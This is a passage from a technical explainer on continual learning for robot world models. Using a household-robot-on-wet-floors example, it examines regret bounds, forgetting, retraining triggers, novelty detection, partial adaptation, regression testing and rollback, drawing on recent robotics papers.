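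Regret also counts only errors on steps that happen. If the predictor forgets wet floors during a dry month, the forgetting doesn't affect its regret until the floor is wet again. The best fixed weights may also predict badly on wet floors, so a predictor with zero regret can be just as wrong there.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions, although the paper calls them mild. One requires that after $t$ steps, the matrix $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ for any input is within $1/(\lambda t)$ of the average over all inputs so far, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. After a million steps, every input must therefore be within a millionth of the average, which rules out unusual inputs such as skids. The two-weight predictor breaks this assumption by the third step. Its dry and wet matrices are 0.8 apart, so at least one is always 0.4 or more from the average, but the limit at step three is at most 0.33.

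Another assumption requires all the targets to be zero or positive, but the targets are changes in state, which can be negative, as when a robot brakes and its speed falls.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is very loose. With the benchmark's settings, $K$ is 1,200 and $D$ is 24,300. If $c_y$ is the largest possible size of a target, the full bound after a million steps is more than $10^{12}c_y^2$. A model that always predicts no change would have a total error of at most $10^6c_y^2$. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows over extremely long runs and doesn't explain the good results in the experiments.

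The predictor may still perform well. Liu and colleagues cite established results that the exact solution, which refits all the weights, has regret of order $\log T$ in linear regression. The proof for the faster update relies on the doubtful assumptions.

### When the predictor can still forget

Keeping all past data in $A$ and $B$ prevents forgetting only if the features can fit all of it. Without a moisture sensor, for example, dry and wet floors produce the same features, so the model can only predict the average target, like the single constant described earlier. Its prediction is 1 after ten steps on wet floors and falls to 0.01 after 990 more on dry floors. The later data make it inaccurate on wet floors even though the update rule was applied exactly.

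Features that are too coarse can have the same effect if they put wet and dry floors in the same bins. On Continual Bench, a model with five bins per axis slightly underfitted the environment, while models with seven, nine and eleven all worked well. An engineer can add bins with little extra computation per step, because the number of active features stays the same, but this makes $A$ larger. The engineer can instead count each skid many times when adding it to $A$ and $B$, which is the reweighting described earlier and has the same drawbacks.

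The small penalty on large weights can also worsen predictions in rare situations if it grows over time. The Online Agent adds a fixed amount, 0.005, to the diagonal of $A$. Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper also describes a fixed amount, but its code first divides $A$ and $B$ by the number of steps, so the penalty in effect grows as the robot runs. With the code's example setting of 0.00001, it reaches 10 after a million steps. If the two-weight predictor then received its tenth wet sample, the update would set the moisture weight to 0.49 instead of 1.25, and the wet-floor prediction would be 0.39. With the fixed penalty of 0.005, the prediction would be 0.999. The growing penalty hardly affects common situations, because their entries in $A$ grow just as fast.

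As with replay, perfect memory is a disadvantage if the dynamics change. After 10,000 stops on old tyres, the predictor needs another 10,000 on new tyres to move its prediction halfway from the old stopping distance to the new one, unless its features show which tyres the robot has.

Complex inputs are a further limit. Liu and colleagues compared their features with a neural network at removing noise from small image patches. The features had a lower error than the network on 9-pixel patches (0.028 against 0.036), about the same error on 36-pixel patches, and a higher error on 49-pixel patches (0.040 against 0.033). They didn't test their world model on camera images or on robots with very large states, such as a simulated humanoid. The household robot could use this predictor if its state consists of position, speed and a moisture reading. To recognise wet tiles from camera images, it would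 first need another network to turn the images into a small set of features, and that network could forget.

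## Updating a predictor while the agent is deployed

Once the household robot is working in a kitchen, an update to its predictor can introduce errors that nobody notices until the floor is next mopped. The engineer therefore has to decide when the robot should update, which weights may change, how to test the result and when to restore an earlier version.

### How often deployed agents learn

Most agents don't learn after deployment, so these decisions don't arise. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write in *Position* that reinforcement learning agents "typically stop learning" once deployed. Developers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning and so had good reason to look for deployed examples, but they describe only two commercial systems in detail, neither of which involves a world model. One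 is Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect new data and update its policy every one and a half to two hours. The other is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which updates its value estimates as results come in.

The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes continual learning as running in "slower outer loops", separate from moment-to-moment control. The experiments below are therefore research prototypes rather than common practice.

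Freezing the predictor would preserve what the household robot has learned about wet floors, but the robot would also keep predicting stopping distances for its original tyres. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen agent gets less safe as its parts wear. An intermediate option is to update the weights only after something goes wrong.

### Prediction error as a trigger

A predictor provides its own warning signal, because the robot can compare each prediction with what happened next. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use this signal to start and stop training in DreamerV3. At each step, the world model predicts the next 15 states. If the state has $d$ variables, the average error is

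$$e_t = \frac{1}{15\,d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\big|\hat x^{(j)}_{t+i} - x^{(j)}_{t+i}\big| ,$$

where $\hat x$ is a predicted value and $x$ the measured one. The method calculates a similar error for rewards. It keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of both errors, and if either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent starts to retrain its world model and policy. Training ends when the errors, the reward and several internal training signals have settled.

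Domberg and Schildbach tested this on three machines:

- **A simulated two-legged walker.** They halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint. Most measures were returning to their old values within 10,000 steps, though the walker still tripped occasionally.
- **A simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot.** They cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg to a third. Its gait stabilised after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, on average. In one run the measures never settled, and the method gave up.
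- **A real model car at one-tenth scale.** They moved it from simulation to a real track. It drove steadily after about eight minutes and regained its simulated level of reward after about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes.

They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip, much as a wet floor does for the household robot. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error barely changed. The error for one variable, the car's rate of turning, had risen sharply, but averaging over all the variables hid the increase.

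Suppose the household robot tracks ten variables, each with a usual error of 0.1, and the average of the ten errors has a standard deviation of 0.01. If a skid raises the speed error to 0.3, the average rises to 0.12, which is only two standard deviations above normal, so the trigger does not fire. If the errors vary independently, the speed error alone is more than six standard deviations above its mean. Monitoring each variable separately would detect this skid but produce more false alarms. At ten decisions a second for eight hours a day, a single normally distributed error exceeds the upper threshold by chance on about 390 steps a day, and ten errors would together do so ten times as often.

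The trigger also reacts late. At ten steps a second, the household robot would need 1.5 seconds to complete a 15-step comparison, and by then it may have hit the cupboard. The trigger can miss slow changes too. If the tyres wear down over months, the rolling mean can rise along with the error, so no single step looks unusual.

Finally, the method assumes that a policy fails where its predictor fails, because both learned from the same data. Nijjer's agent was an exception, since its predictor still modelled a puzzle correctly when its policy could no longer solve it. A predictor can accurately predict the policy's failures, and then there is no prediction error to trigger an update.

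### Forgotten and new situations look alike

Suppose the household robot slides on a tiled floor and its prediction error jumps to 2.0. It may have forgotten wet tiles, or it may have met spilled cooking oil for the first time. The error is the same in both cases because it measures only the distance between prediction and outcome, but the best responses differ. The robot could handle a forgotten situation by training on its old recordings or consulting an earlier version of its predictor, but it has to collect data on a new one.

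Domberg and Schildbach's method responds to both in the same way. It starts a fresh replay buffer after every detected change, since older transitions may come from different dynamics. They chose this because a car that kept training on data from before its grip changed might continue to corner too fast. They accept that the agent may relearn familiar situations less efficiently, and suggest multi-task training for changes that come back regularly, as wet floors do.

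A short event, such as a skid, can also trigger an update that contains almost no examples of it. If a skid lasts 20 steps and the resulting training lasts 10,000, or about 17 minutes, the robot has usually left the wet tiles for dry floor long before training ends. Wet steps then make up only 0.2% of the new buffer, and the older recordings of skids have been removed.

Comparing saved versions of the predictor can distinguish the two cases, because an older version may still predict a forgotten situation well. Domberg and Schildbach describe a similar method from 2006, by da Silva and colleagues, which keeps one predictor and one policy for each environment and creates a new pair only when no existing predictor is accurate enough. This avoids forgetting, but the agent has to train each new pair from scratch.

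### Detecting novelty before acting

A robot can also look for unfamiliar situations in its plans, before it acts on them. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a second network to the world model DINO-WM. This network is a variational autoencoder, like DRAGO's generator, trained on the same images as the world model. It rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a measure of novelty. The planner minimises

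$$L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{novelty}}(z_i),$$

where $L_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $z_i$ are the predicted states along the way and $w$ sets the weight of novelty.

In simulation, a robot arm pushed small particles, pushed a rope and moved a cloth. The world models had deliberately small training sets. The table gives the distance between the final arrangement and the goal, averaged over five scenes.

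| Task | Without novelty cost | With novelty cost |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.362 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 |

These results use the best of four novelty cost weights for each task, and a weight of 0.125 made performance on the particle task worse than having no novelty cost. With only five scenes per task, the small gain on particles could easily be chance, while the gain on cloth is more convincing.

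The method steers the robot away from novel states but doesn't start an update. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that this biases it against unseen states. The household robot would break fewer plates in the short run, but wet floors would become even rarer in its data. The detector can also make the predictor seem more reliable than it is. If the detector was trained on wet floors last year and then kept fixed, it would still classify them as familiar after the predictor had forgotten them. However, a high prediction error in a state classified as familiar would be a useful sign that the predictor has forgotten it or that the dynamics have changed.

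### Changing a small part of the network

Suppose the robot has decided to update. Retraining every weight gives it the most freedom to adapt and also to forget. Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, instead adjust about 1% of a predictor's parameters. Their machine is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, and its predictor trained entirely in simulation. For each weight matrix $W$ in the network, the adapted version is

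$$W + U\,\Sigma\,P\,V^{\top}.$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the five strongest output and input directions of the original matrix, and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. All three stay fixed, and only $P$, a 5 × 5 matrix that starts at zero, can change. The network has four weight matrices, so the robot adjusts 100 numbers, which the onboard computer can do in flight.

Altawaitan and Atanasov attached a load that raised the quadrotor's mass by 35%. Adaptation reduced its position error by 21% on a figure-of-eight course (from 0.136 m to 0.107 m) and by 26% on a circle (from 0.134 m to 0.099 m). The quadrotor reached its intended height in about seven seconds with adaptation, but stayed too low without it.

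Setting $P$ to zero restores the original predictor exactly. But a small update can still cause a lot of forgetting while it is active, and the paper doesn't test for this. For example, after the two-weight predictor from earlier has fitted the wet floor, its weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$. A low-rank update with a single adjustable number can only scale both weights by the same factor, so training on dry floors, where the target is 0, shrinks both to zero. The wet-floor prediction then falls from 1 to 0, compared with 0.64 under ordinary training. A hundred adjustable numbers allow more freedom than one, but they still act along the network's strongest directions, which many situations probably share.

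### Changing only the dynamics, slowly

Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, adapt DreamerV3 to a damaged robot. Damage changes how the robot moves but not its goal, so they freeze the parts of the model that interpret observations and predict rewards, and update only those that predict how the model's internal state evolves. To limit forgetting, they also reduce the world model's learning rate by a factor of ten. The policy then retrains on imagined sequences and needs no new reward signal, which would be hard to obtain in space.

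The experiments simulated three failures: a rover drove with its front-right wheel locked, a spacecraft lost three of its 12 thrusters, and a robot arm had to drive screws with a tool bent by 15 degrees. Each agent had 60 minutes to adapt, with three random seeds per task. All three agents failed badly without adaptation. When they adapted, their performance recovered quickly at first but then became unstable and declined, most clearly for the spacecraft and the arm.

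Orsula and colleagues blame the decline on the continuing updates, which they think overwrote general knowledge from pre-training. They also suggest that the internal states drifted away from those the frozen reward predictor was trained on. An agent with access to true rewards performed nearly as well as one retrained from scratch, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the decline. The first is harder to judge because they report no test on an undamaged robot. The lower learning rate didn't prevent the decline, and freezing one part of a network doesn't preserve its function if the parts that feed it keep changing.

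### Keeping the weights and changing the context

A predictor can also adapt without changing its weights if it has an extra input that describes current conditions. Fujii, Kameda and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Adaptation to Non-Stationary Environments via Latent Trend Embedding for Robotics*, call this input a Trend ID. Their robots pick up chopped onions or sliced chillies in three factories, and their network predicts how heavy each handful is from a depth image and the depth of the grasp. Moisture changes the weight without changing the image much, so handfuls with the same image and grasp depth can differ in weight.

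During training, the network learns a separate Trend ID for each sample, with penalties that make the IDs change smoothly over time. Without these penalties, the network could store each sample's answer in its ID without using the image. In a new environment, the weights stay fixed, and the robot searches for the Trend ID that best fits 5 to 10 weighed handfuls.

The household robot could do the same without a moisture sensor. Suppose its predictor gives the stopping distance as $0.2 + 0.8z$ metres, where $z$ is 0 on dry tiles and 1 on wet ones. A few stops are enough to estimate $z$. If stopping distances vary by 20 cm, the average of five stops is off by about 9 cm. When the floor dries, $z$ returns to 0, and the formula is unchanged. RIFT also estimates a hidden rule this way.

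The approach can't describe a condition that the fixed network can't represent, such as a floor so sticky that $z$ would have to affect steering as well. It also needs several outcomes to identify a condition, and the first may be an accident. The experimental support is thin too. Fujii and colleagues collected 900 samples and held out two of 20 sequences for testing. They show that the estimated Trend IDs fell among those from training, but they don't report how accurately the network predicted the weights.

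Storing the adaptation outside the weights also changes how long it lasts. In their review *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that where a robot stores task information determines how long that information lasts and what happens on a reset. If the household robot restarts on a mopping day and loses $z$, it has to skid a few more times to estimate $z$ again.

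| Study | What changes | Result | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domberg and Schildbach | The whole world model and policy | Model car recovered in 33 minutes | Load a saved copy |
| Altawaitan and Atanasov | 100 numbers in the predictor | Quadrotor's position error fell by 21% and 26% | Set them to zero |
| Orsula and colleagues | The dynamics parts and the policy | Simulated space robots recovered, then declined | Load a saved copy |
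| Fujii and colleagues | A context vector | No accuracy reported | Restore the old vector |

### Returning the robot to normal conditions

None of these four studies returns its robot to the old conditions after the robot has adapted to new ones, but *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) does. Its method, TEMPO, updates a walking robot's policy while the robot works. The critic, a network that estimates the value of each action, stays frozen after training. Every 128 steps, TEMPO adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimated values, using a term that discourages reliance on overconfident estimates.

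On a real four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with weights attached to two legs, four minutes of adaptation raised the average score from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. Alfarra and colleagues tested for forgetting in simulation, where the Go2 adapted to increasingly heavy loads on a leg or its torso. They then removed the load, stopped all updates and let the robot walk on flat ground again. It immediately performed as well as the original policy. A simpler method that only maximised the critic's estimates gave the same result.

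This is good evidence that long adaptation to heavy loads needn't damage normal walking. It is much weaker evidence about whether a predictor would remember wet floors, because TEMPO changes a policy and has no world model. "Normal" here also means flat ground without a load, the only condition in which the policy had originally trained, so the robot had no rare skill to lose and the test measured whether it kept its most practised one. A closer test would train a predictor mostly on dry ground with occasional slippery patches, adapt it to heavy loads, and then measure its predictions on the slippery patches.

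### A test for rare situations

*Physical AI* (2026), another review, recommends version control and regression testing for robots whose learning changes their parameters. Regression testing, a software engineering practice, checks that a new version still does what the old one did. The review describes a loop in which developers record experience from deployment, look for gaps, collect data to fill them, update the model offline, and validate the new version before it replaces the old one on the robot.

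Validating the predictor on rare situations requires separate recordings and a separate score for each one, such as wet floors, thick carpet and heavy trays, because an average would hide a failure in any of them. These recordings must stay out of training. A robot that has recorded only ten skids can hardly spare any for testing, so the manufacturer might collect test skids on a wet floor in its laboratory, with plastic plates. The test should also run the predictor as many steps ahead as the planner does, since small errors can grow with each step.

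The engineer needs enough examples of each situation to tell a harmful update from chance variation. Suppose the engineer compares the old and new predictors on the same skids, and the change in error varies between skids with a standard deviation of 20 cm. With four skids, the average change is uncertain by about 10 cm, so a real worsening of 10 cm could go unnoticed. About 25 skids would give an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless update. The skids should come from different days, because those from one afternoon share the same water, tiles and tray.

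Testing many situations requires a stricter limit for each test. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, 64% of harmless updates would fail at least one. Reducing the combined rate to about 5% would raise the number of skids needed from about 25 to 53. The test set also needs to be kept up to date. After a change of tyres, a correct update will do worse on the old recordings, and an engineer who didn't know about the change would reject it.

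Such testing takes time, which conflicts with learning at every step. Behdin and colleagues recommend treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", but they also want developers to monitor performance continually and keep a fallback policy. One compromise is to let a copy of the predictor learn in the background while the robot acts on the last version that passed. The robot then adapts more slowly, perhaps once a night. That would be fast enough to adjust to a new kitchen but too slow if a motor failed halfway through a delivery. A small, reversible adjustment would be more useful in that case.

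None of the studies in this section tests an updated predictor on a protected set of rare situations. The parts of such a test are routine in software development, but it is unclear how often the test would catch harmful forgetting in a working robot.

### Going back

A saved copy of the earlier predictor can be compared with the updated one and can replace it if the update fails. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) treats versioning and rollback of separate skill modules as part of running long-lived robots. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A model with 12 million parameters, the size that Domberg and Schildbach used, takes up 48 MB at four bytes per parameter, so a year of daily copies would need about 17.5 GB.

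A rollback should restore the predictor and policy together. If the policy takes the world model's internal states as input, an old policy may respond wrongly to the states of a newer model, as happened when Nijjer froze a policy and kept training the world model. The saved copy should also include any context vector and the running averages that the trigger uses.

It is harder to decide when to go back to the old version. If the new version fails the wet-floor test before release, the robot keeps the old one. If the failure appears only in use, the engineer can run both versions on the surprising steps and see which predicts them better. A worn tyre may make both wrong, and then going back doesn't help. Domberg and Schildbach note that when to stop adapting also depends on the setting. A damaged inspection robot in a factory may only need to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, but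 a rover on another planet has to keep adapting.

Restoring the earlier copy also removes whatever the robot has learned since that copy was made. If the robot spent those weeks in a new house, the restored predictor has been trained on wet floors but not on the new hallway. The engineer could retrain it on recordings from the new house and the stored recordings of skids, and test it again before the robot carries any plates.
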